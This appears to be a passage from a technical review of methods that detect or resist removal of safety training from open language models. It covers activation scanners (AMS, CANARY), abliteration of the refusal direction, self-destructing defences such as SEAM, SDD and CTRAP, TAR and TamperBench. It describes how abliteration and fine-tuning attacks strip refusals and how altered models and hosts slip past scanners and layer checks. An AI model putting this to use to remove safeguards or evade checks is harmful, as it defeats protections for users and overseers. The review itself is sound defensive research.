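Choosing which layers to check also involves a compromise. Checking the most influential layers every time catches most harmful changes, but a host that knows the policy can alter any other layer undetected. In a test with such hosts, 4.0% of attacks changed the output undetected under a fixed choice of layers, compared with 10.6% under a purely random choice. But the fixed choice missed every alteration outside the chosen layers, including those that happened not to change the output. An attacker who wants to remove refusals would presumably look for the rare changes that do affect the output, so the 4.0% is not very reassuring. Baser and colleagues recommend mixing fixed and random choices, so that every layer has some chance of being checked.

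TensorCommitments also requires the verifier to have the correct weights, which is easy for open models. For a closed model, the developer or an auditor would have to do the checking, whereas the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof needs only a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, these methods do not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

All of them also depend on the host's cooperation. Fang and colleagues point out that proofs of inference work only after a provider installs them, while anyone can send questions to a relay that has installed nothing.

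## AMS: scanning activations for removed safety training

Hashes and proofs of inference can show that a model has changed, but not whether the changed model still refuses harmful requests. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) to check this more directly, by measuring a pattern that safety training is supposed to leave in a model's activations. A harmless change such as quantisation breaks a hash but should barely affect the AMS result. AMS has to read activations, so it suits people who download models and platforms that host model files, but customers who see only a model's answers can't use it.

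### Safety-modified models in circulation

The figure of 8,608 safety-modified repositories comes from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). The paper searched Hugging Face, up to 9 September 2025, for repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. These repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts and had about 43 million recorded downloads. Repositories from five accounts made up over 60% of the downloads.

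The count is approximate because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can match models with intact safeguards, and because many repositories hold compressed copies of the same model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates originals from copies. By early March 2026 it had found 12,360 repositories, including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates uncensoring appeared in November 2025.

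Most of the models found in both surveys were openly labeled as altered. A scanner would be more useful for detecting an altered copy that somebody has uploaded under the original's name, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

### The refusal direction and abliteration

At any one layer, a model's activations for a prompt are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single direction in this space that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *Abliteration* makes the erasure permanent by editing the weights.

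However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Minionese* (2026), showed that the directions they extracted for harmfulness and refusal work separately. This finding matters more for a scanner because it means a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

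### How AMS scans a model

AMS uses three sets of 16 prompt pairs. The sets cover harmful content, prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and refusal. The prompts in a pair resemble each other, but only one is harmful. For example, one asks how to build an explosive device at home and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse. For each set, AMS works as follows:

1. Run the prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token, in layers 40% to 80% of the way through.
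2. Subtract the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a direction, v.
3. Measure how far along v each prompt lies, and compute how well the two groups separate.
4. Keep the layer where they separate best.

The separation is

separation = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / s

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along v. The pooled standard deviation, s, measures the typical spread within the groups. If the harmful prompts average 9, the harmless ones average 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4.

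*Tier one* needs no reference value. It takes the lowest separation among the three sets and gives a pass above 3.5, a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and a critical result below 2.0.

*Tier two* compares the model with a stored record of the original. It requires the two directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the separation to have changed by less than 20%. The record is about 50 kilobytes, so a developer could easily publish one.

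AMS runs 96 prompts through the model but doesn't generate any answers. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on an A100 GPU. Google's launch post, *Introducing AMS* (2026), misleadingly says the tool works "without sending a single prompt".

### Results from 14 models

Messenger scanned 14 models and also gave each one 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Instruction-tuned models are the developers' finished chat models, which normally include safety training. Base models come from the stage before that. The separations below are for the harmful-content prompts.

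| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruction-tuned | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | instruction-tuned | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2b | instruction-tuned | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9b | instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | instruction-tuned | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
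| Mistral-7B | instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9b | abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol | uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin-2.9.4 | uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin-2.9 | uncensored fine-tune | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
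| Llama-3.2-3B | base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

The compliance figures are rough. A program searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases, so it could have counted a useless answer as compliance. DarkIdol's 97% seems to include a partial answer counted as half, since twenty prompts couldn't otherwise give that figure.

All six models that scored below 3.5 complied with at least three-quarters of the requests. Two of the eight models that scored above 3.5 complied with nearly every request. A low score was therefore better evidence of a problem than a high score was of safety.

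Across the 14 models, separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.546, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. Messenger calls the signal moderate. The rank correlation was −0.423, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Among the six unmodified chat models that passed, the score was a poor guide to behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Gemma-2-9b but complied with 57% of the requests, while Gemma-2-9b complied with 5%.

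Messenger had set the thresholds using these same models. To test the thresholds more fairly, he used *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which recomputes them from 13 models and uses them to classify the fourteenth. This put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category. The pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model he left out.

Two of the four errors were passes, for the altered Gemma and DarkIdol. In the other two, the scan was arguably right. It rated the abliterated Llama as critical when the expected category was only a warning, and it also rated Mistral, an ordinary chat model, as critical. Mistral complied with 95% of the requests, but nobody had tampered with it, so tier one can't distinguish a model that has lost its safeguards from one that never had strong ones.

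### How much a score depends on the prompts

The 95% intervals show how much each score might change with different prompts. To compute them, Messenger drew 16 pairs at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculated the separation, repeating this 1,000 times. Across all three sets of prompts, the typical interval was 3.36 wide, and 62% of the intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. Dolphin-2.9 clearly failed with a score of 1.32, but its interval reached 4.08.

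AMS also tends to overestimate high scores because it uses the same prompts to choose the direction and measure the separation. Llama-3.2-3B's score of 8.37, for example, is above the top of its interval.

Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. That is more cautious, but 3.5 would no longer work as a pass mark, because only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would still reach it. Both Gemma models, which refused the most requests, would fail. More prompt pairs would probably narrow the intervals, and they would add little time to a scan that takes under a minute.

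Quantisation had much less effect. In an earlier test, storing Llama-3.1-8B with 4 bits per weight lowered its separation from 5.67 to 5.42. This 4.4% drop was the largest change Messenger measured from quantisation. Dolphin-2.9 scored 1.32 before and after. These results are encouraging because most uncensored repositories hold compressed copies, but they cover only two models.

### Four kinds of safety modification

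Messenger sorts modifications by their effect on separation and direction. The similarity column gives each example's similarity to its original or, for Dolphin-2.9, to the closest published chat model.

| What the scan found | Example | Separation | Similarity | Tier one | Tier two, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little separation | Dolphin-2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | critical | fail |
| Less separation, changed direction | abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 | 0.55 | warning | fail |
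| Normal separation, changed direction | abliterated Gemma-2-9b | 4.54 | 0.83 | pass | fail |
| Normal separation and direction | DarkIdol | 5.45 | no figure given | pass | pass |

Dolphin's developer trained it from a base model on data with refusals filtered out, so it never learned the usual separation. Messenger puts unmodified base models in the same group.

The uploaders of the altered Llama and Gemma models both called their method abliteration, but they used different procedures. Similarity to the original direction fell to 0.30 at one layer in the altered Llama, but never fell below 0.70 in the altered Gemma. The altered Gemma's separation also closely followed the original's from layer to layer. Separation in both Gemma models fell below the pass mark of 3.5 at the same two layers, so checking every layer would have flagged the original too.

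Two of the five deliberately modified models in the study therefore passed tier one. But Google's launch post says the structure "collapses" when somebody removes safety training, and lists fine-tuning and abliteration among the causes.

### DarkIdol, the model that passed both tiers

DarkIdol is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. *AMS* (2026), a preprint posted 17 days before the launch, noted that DarkIdol had unexpectedly passed, and suggested that either its "uncensored" label was wrong or its training had preserved the pattern. In Messenger's later test, DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful requests, so the label was right.

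Scanning other layers didn't help. DarkIdol's separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. Messenger reports that DarkIdol's direction was preserved but gives no similarity figure, so it is hard to tell by how much it passed tier two. Messenger suggests that DarkIdol's training, which its developer has not documented, may have changed how the model turns its activations into words while leaving the middle layers mostly unchanged.

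This could happen if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found. A model can then stop refusing and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. AMS may be measuring mainly that distinction.

The refusal prompts in AMS don't solve the problem, because they too are pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The abliterated Llama scored 5.96 on them and Dolphin-2.9 scored 4.05, both well above the pass mark. Tier one flagged these two models only because of the harmful-content prompts.

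Another result in the paper's appendix casts doubt on the idea that separation comes from safety training. The base version of Gemma-2-9b, which had no instruction tuning, passed with a score of 5.29 on the harmful-content prompts, higher than the chat model's 4.66. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues) also found that safe and unsafe concepts can be separated inside pretrained models. The two Llama base models scored below 1, so the pattern may depend on the model family. For Gemma, at least, a pass is weak evidence that safety training is present.

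Asking the models harmful questions exposed both DarkIdol and the altered Gemma. Messenger contrasts the speed of AMS with that of HarmBench, which takes 30 to 60 minutes, but the study's own 20 requests took only two or three minutes. The better argument for AMS is that someone can train a model to refuse well-known test questions and comply with others. Messenger recommends using AMS first and then testing the behaviour of any model that passes.

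### Did tier two catch the altered Gemma?

Messenger reports that tier two detected the altered Gemma model, and calls his earlier decision to present tier two as optional a mistake. But the published figures don't meet the stated conditions for a failure. At the layer where the original Gemma separated best, the two directions had a similarity of 0.83, above the limit of 0.8. Separation fell from 4.70 to 4.01, and

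(4.70 − 4.01) / 4.70 ≈ 15%

is within the limit of 20%. The average similarity across layers was also about 0.83.

Messenger counts the altered Gemma as a failure because similarity fell below 0.8 at most of the layers he examined, with a minimum of 0.70. But the published procedure selects one layer for each set of prompts and has no rule for counting layers that fail. Under that procedure, the model passes both tiers, so tier two failed only models that tier one had already flagged.

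The released software is even more lenient. Its PyPI page, *AMS*, gives a similarity limit of 0.7, and the altered Gemma's similarity never fell below that at any layer.

Raising the limit to 0.85 would catch this model, but the right limit depends on how far legitimate changes move the direction. Xu and Sheng measured something similar for modified versions of seven models. The table shows how many of their models would fail at different limits.

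| Limit | Quantised copies | Ordinary fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.85 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

These figures are a rough guide, because Xu and Sheng used thousands of prompts and averaged the direction over many layers. Still, the limit should probably depend on what the file is supposed to be. For a file offered as a quantised copy of the original, a limit near 0.95 would allow for rounding and still catch the altered Gemma. If the file is offered as a fine-tuned version, a similarity of 0.83 is unremarkable, and no single limit would reliably separate harmless fine-tuning from the removal of safeguards.

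A rule that fails any model with a layer below 0.8 would also catch the altered Gemma. Before adopting it, a verifier would need to know how often harmless variants have a layer that low, which Messenger did not measure.

### CANARY: comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning

AMS also depends on the right prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that methods that analyse activations from a fixed set of data can find only behaviour that shows up in that data. The threat diagram in Google's launch post includes backdoors with hidden triggers, but Messenger's study did not include a model known to contain a backdoor.

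CANARY, which Parekh published in June 2026, does not need prompts that somebody has labelled harmful or harmless. It is for a company that has a trusted original model and a fine-tuned version of it, and worries that someone slipped harmful examples into the training data. It compares the two models' *hidden states*, another name for the activations passed between layers:

1. Run 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the relevant field through both models.
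2. At a middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Pass the difference through a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the original model to describe activations as a combination of a few features.
4. Remove the features that mostly reflect style and formatting.
5. Convert what remains back into activations, square the values and add them up.

The result is a score for each prompt,

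S(x) = ‖filtered change in activations‖²

and CANARY averages the scores. An unusually high average suggests contamination.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice and made between 1% and 20% of the examples harmful. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a contaminated case higher than a clean one, was 1.000 at every level of contamination. A method that exaggerates the effects of the fine-tuning and then looks for harmful text in the model's answers found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

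CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5 for models fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, so it was not just detecting that a model had been fine-tuned. This is an advantage over ESF, which flags harmless and harmful fine-tuning alike.

According to the paper's abstract, the perfect result at 1% holds across four model architectures, but the experiments show it for only one. At 5% contamination, three of the four reached at least 0.95, and SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82. Parekh attributes the lower figure to larger natural variation in that model's scores.

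He also gives a formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful examples:

r\* = Φ⁻¹(A) · σ√2 / c

Here A is the target AUROC, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ is the spread of the scores, and c is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. The paper gives σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25 and a limit of about 0.3% for Qwen, but with those values of σ and c and a target of 0.95, the formula gives about 5.5%. The formula also assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, but the measured gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% and only 3.67 at 20%. The detection results don't depend on this formula, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how CANARY would perform on other models.

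Rewriting the harmful examples in a gentler clinical style did not reduce detection. Fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that evading detection this way is self-defeating, because such a small change also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. That may be too optimistic. Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA to remove most of the safeguards from a 70B model for under $200, though their adapter may have been larger.

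CANARY's features can also help repair a model. In a Qwen model with 5% contamination, suppressing the most-changed features reduced the rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making the text less fluent.

| | AMS | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 48 harmful–harmless pairs | 10–30 unlabelled prompts |
| Trusted original | only for tier two | always |
| Largest model tested | 9B | 2B |
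| Harmful change tested | removed or missing safety training | harmful medical advice in training data |
| Weakest result | missed DarkIdol in both tiers | AUROC of about 0.82 for SmolLM2 and small LoRA adapters |

Parekh lists needing a trusted original model as one of CANARY's limitations. An operator also needs scores from fine-tuned versions known to be clean, because the alarm threshold is two standard deviations above their average score. Those versions should resemble the one being tested, which may be hard to arrange when an outside supplier did the fine-tuning.

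CANARY might detect a model like DarkIdol because it measures changes in many features instead of one direction. But if DarkIdol's training mostly affected the last few layers, a comparison at a middle layer could miss it too. Parekh did not test abliterated models or models fine-tuned to remove refusals.

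## Models trained to fail when their safeguards are fine-tuned away

No outside check helps when someone alters their own copy of an open model. Some researchers therefore train the model so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples also damages its other abilities.

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) trace the idea to a 2023 proposal for "self-destructing" models, which stronger attacks could still overcome. They call their own version SEAM.

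### How SEAM ties harmful training to general ability

Fine-tuning is a long series of small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss on some examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful questions with harmful answers, and g_b the gradient for ordinary questions with ordinary answers. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights θ to

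θ′ = θ − η · g_a

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b)

SEAM trains the model until this cosine is negative, so the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Suppose both gradients have size 1, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the cosine is −0.5. Each step of harmful fine-tuning then raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to comply with harmful requests.

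The full training loss has three terms:

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd

- **L_sd**, the self-destructive term, is the cosine itself. Lowering it pushes the two gradients apart.
- **L_ul**, the unlearning term, is minus the loss on harmful answers. Lowering it makes those answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back, and each step does more damage.
- **L_up**, the utility-preservation term, is the loss on refusals of the same harmful questions, which GPT-4o wrote.

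The last term's name is a little odd, because the term contains no ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues report that it preserved ordinary ability better than training on ordinary tasks did. When they left it out, the model performed close to chance even before an attack. When they left out L_sd, attacks barely reduced general ability, which confirms that L_sd is the term that makes the model fail when attacked.

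L_sd already contains gradients, so training on it calls for the Hessian. For a 7B model, this matrix of second derivatives would have about 49 billion billion entries. SEAM estimates the part it needs by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

H · v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here v is the direction of interest and ε is a small number. In theory a smaller ε gives a better estimate, but rounding errors dominate if it is too small. A value of 0.001 worked, while values a thousand times smaller or ten times larger either damaged the model before any fine-tuning or weakened the trap.

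### Refusal under weak attacks, collapse under strong ones

The main experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Training took 500 steps, with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. The researchers then attacked the trained model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 other harmful examples at five learning rates, repeating each attack 20 times.

In the table, harmfulness is a trained classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful questions, and ability is the model's average accuracy on four general tests. Both are percentages. Before the attacks, harmfulness was 5.0 with and without SEAM, and ability was 51.6 without it and 50.8 with it.

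| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5× | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4× | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5× | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10× | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lower rates, the SEAM model mostly kept refusing. At the two highest, it collapsed and answered harmful questions with strings of commas and short words such as "the", "to" and "a". An ability score of about 26 is close to guessing on tests with four options. The harmfulness score in the last row is zero because the model can no longer write a sentence.

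The damage was hard to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples, trying ordinary, harmful and mixed data, but its ability score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. They suggest that a full repair might cost as much as training a model from scratch.

The researchers count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30, and they say that none of their main attacks achieved this. By the same test, three of their additional runs did:

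- Llama-2-7B reached a harmfulness of 11.7 with an ability of 49.7, when the attack used categories of harm that SEAM's training had left out.
- Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 with an ability of 35.5.
- Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5 with an ability of 40.4.

These are narrow failures, and undefended copies of the two Llama-3 models scored above 77 under the same attacks. SEAM also reduced ability more in newer models. Before any attack, Llama-3.1-8B lost about six points, compared with less than one for Llama-2-7B.

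Abliteration is a much bigger gap in SEAM's protection. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without. This makes sense because SEAM is designed to make a model fail when it is trained on harmful examples, and abliteration edits the weights without that training. Further training the SEAM model on more varied refusals reduced abliteration's success rate to 36%.

### Self-Degraded Defense and the collapse trap

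In *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect from ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. They paired about 8,000 harmful questions with good answers to unrelated questions, so that a question about killing someone might get instructions for making coffee. They used a separate model to compare each question with its answer, and replaced any answer that was too closely related.

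Harmful fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer and lowers the probability of the model's original response. That response is a refusal in an ordinary chat model but a fluent, well-informed passage in an SDD model, so the attacker trains the SDD model away from good writing in general. Chen and colleagues support this with a proof, but it shows only that a decline in general writing ability happens under some conditions.

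Harmful fine-tuning cut the MMLU score of an SDD version of Llama-2-7B-chat from 47.0 to 29.3. The share of its answers with the highest harm rating stayed at 0% after training on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, while the undefended model's share reached 80% after training on 100. The MMLU comparison doesn't include an undefended model after the same attack. However, undefended models' ability scores fell by only a point or two in most of Wang and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2, so SDD probably accounts for most of the drop.

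SDD models answer harmful questions with irrelevant text instead of refusing, which would puzzle an honest user. The researchers also trained a version that first states its refusal, and it resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as the original.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, choose in advance what the broken model will do. Their "collapse trap" aims for a model that outputs one fixed word, "error", whatever the user writes. The collapse loss measures how far a model is from that state:

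ℓ_collapse = average of −log p("error" | preceding text)

During safety training, the method takes one imaginary step of harmful fine-tuning and measures the collapse loss there:

total loss = ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α · ∇ℓ(θ; harmful data))

The first term keeps the model well behaved at its current weights. The second trains the model to start repeating "error" at the nearby weights that an attacker's fine-tuning would produce.

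After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 65.5% of test prompts without a defence and 11.3% with CTRAP. With the best of the four other defences tested, the rate was 58.0%. Across three models and two kinds of attack, the average rate was 25.1% without a defence and 4.0% with CTRAP.

Yi and colleagues describe the collapse loss as rising sharply during harmful fine-tuning, but by their formula it should fall, since a model that outputs only "error" has a collapse loss near zero. Their sample answer from an attacked model consists almost entirely of "error", so the mistake is probably in the description of the curves.

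### Benign fine-tuning

People download open models largely to adapt them, so a model that failed after ordinary fine-tuning would be useless to its intended users. SEAM and CTRAP passed their developers' own tests for this problem. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, with the CTRAP figures averaged over three models.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, undefended | With SEAM | Three models, undefended | With CTRAP |
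|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| News topics | 90.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| School mathematics | 18.8 | 17.3 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Individual results vary somewhat around the CTRAP averages. On school mathematics, Qwen2-7B scored 57.5% with the trap and 60.5% without it. The SDD version of Llama-2-7B-chat improved slightly on MMLU, from 47.0 to 49.1, after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

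Wang and colleagues also tried a harder case, training on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The SEAM model kept its general ability and wrongly refused 8% of safe requests instead of 16%. It still refused 98% of unsafe requests, while the undefended model dropped from 100% to 90%. The SEAM model may have kept refusing because the formula for the ordinary loss works the same way in both directions. If the gradients oppose each other, a step that improves ordinary answers should also make harmful answers less likely.

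Some legitimate projects need harmful text. A company building a content filter, for example, might train a model on thousands of real threats and scams. That would be a harder test than film reviews because the training data would resemble the data that sets off the trap.

### Is collapse a signal?

Compared with a broken seal, SEAM and SDD are barely tamper-evident, because usually only the person who caused the model to collapse sees it happen. Their main effect is to spoil the model for that person.

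CTRAP is a partial exception because Yi and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company runs the training and hosts the result, so it could notice that a customer's model had begun repeating "error" and look at the data. But Yi and colleagues present the collapse as a way to stop misuse, not to detect it.

Even a person who sees the collapse may mistake it for the result of careless training, which can also ruin a model that contains no trap. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain and colleagues fully fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen3-8B and kept the settings that made it most harmful, however much ability it lost. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Someone who gets gibberish from a SEAM model might reasonably blame the learning rate and try again with a lower one. A model that repeats a single chosen word would be easier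 to recognise.

The absence of collapse is even weaker evidence about whether a model has been retrained. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, with and without SEAM, on ordinary data with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, while the SEAM model's reached only 9.5, a good result for a defence. But the SEAM model's ability score was 50.8 afterwards, almost exactly what it had been before, although the paper describes a gradual decline. Most of the training steps presumably came from the ordinary data and never triggered the collapse. Someone who later downloaded that copy would find that it worked normally and would see no sign of retraining.

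### TAR resists without signalling

Other methods try to make harmful fine-tuning fail without wrecking the model. The best known is TAR (Tamper-Resistant Safeguards), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the harmful loss stays high after them. CTRAP also simulates fine-tuning during training, but for a different purpose.

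Reports of how much fine-tuning such a model withstands vary widely depending on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 57% of a TAR model's answers received the highest harm rating after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, compared with 50% for the undefended model.

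*A Few Steps Further* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. Researchers evaluating a defence have to stop the simulated attack at some point, but a real attacker controls the fine-tuning budget and can keep going.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured models throughout an attack instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous biology for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point t they computed

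score(t) = safety(t) · capability(t)

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two gives a low score to a model that is safe only because it has little capability. The area under this curve is the model's overall result.

TAR came last, at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Both figures are strange. The hazardous questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would get a quarter right and score 0.75 for safety. The TAR model got fewer right than that, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer.

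Poor performance from a TAR model is not a sign of tampering, because the model performs poorly even before it is attacked. Hossain and colleagues tested the developers' released TAR model before any attack, and it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The other TamperTest rankings are less informative. A Llama-3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended model scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The undefended model was also a newer Llama version, so the defence was not the only difference between the two.

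### Deep Ignorance leaves the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts much earlier, with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. If that text contains nothing about a dangerous subject, an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to restore and must teach the model the subject from scratch.

They chose biological threats as the subject and filtered the text in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. A small language model then selected which of these to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text.

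O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed low, and the researchers report that filtering outperformed defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

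Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' knowledge of the subject unchanged, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

Deep Ignorance has clear limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example from a web search. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.
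- The tests measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which is only part of what a real attack would need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, so the researchers had to remove the questions that models could guess.
- Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can use the method.

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, whereas most of the other methods in this reference concern refusals. Filtering would be a poor way to stop a model from writing abuse, because any model needs to know what an insult is. It also leaves no evidence of tampering if someone trains the model for far more than 10,000 steps and restores the missing knowledge, since the only change is that the model knows more biology.

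### TamperBench: seven defences under the same attacks

Developers test their defences in different ways, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to subject them to the same attacks. It uses nine kinds of tampering: two that imitate innocent customisation, six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one that disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pairing of a model and an attack, TamperBench tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within its 10% limit on lost ability.

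Under that limit, a run in which a self-degrading model collapses doesn't count as a successful attack, so the search is for settings that avoid collapse.

The researchers used five defended models that other teams had released, and applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The harmfulness figures below are averages over the malicious attacks.

| Defence | Harmfulness after tampering | General ability |
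|---|---|---|
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | still 0.70 or more on the Llama models | fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two | 0.18 instead of 0.45 in the copy its developers released |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | – |

No defence is clearly the best. TAR had the largest useful effect, but the effect was small and came with a heavy loss of ability. Hossain and colleagues called Triplet a leading defence in an abstract they posted in February 2026. In the abstract of the later conference version, they dropped this claim and wrote that current defences largely fail.

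The SDD result is the most relevant to tamper evidence. In tests by SDD's developers, harmful fine-tuning ruined the model. But TamperBench's search found training settings that made SDD models about as harmful as undefended ones while keeping at least 90% of their ability. Whether the model collapses therefore depends on how the attacker trains it, so collapse is not a reliable sign that someone has removed the safeguards.

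Some defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defence's settings, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This protection could help a company that screens its customers' training data. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher.

Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but greater size does not seem to help. In a smaller trial, undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

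TamperBench did not test SEAM or CTRAP. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reported that simple attacks defeat several defences of this kind, including TAR and SEAM.

### How mature are these methods?

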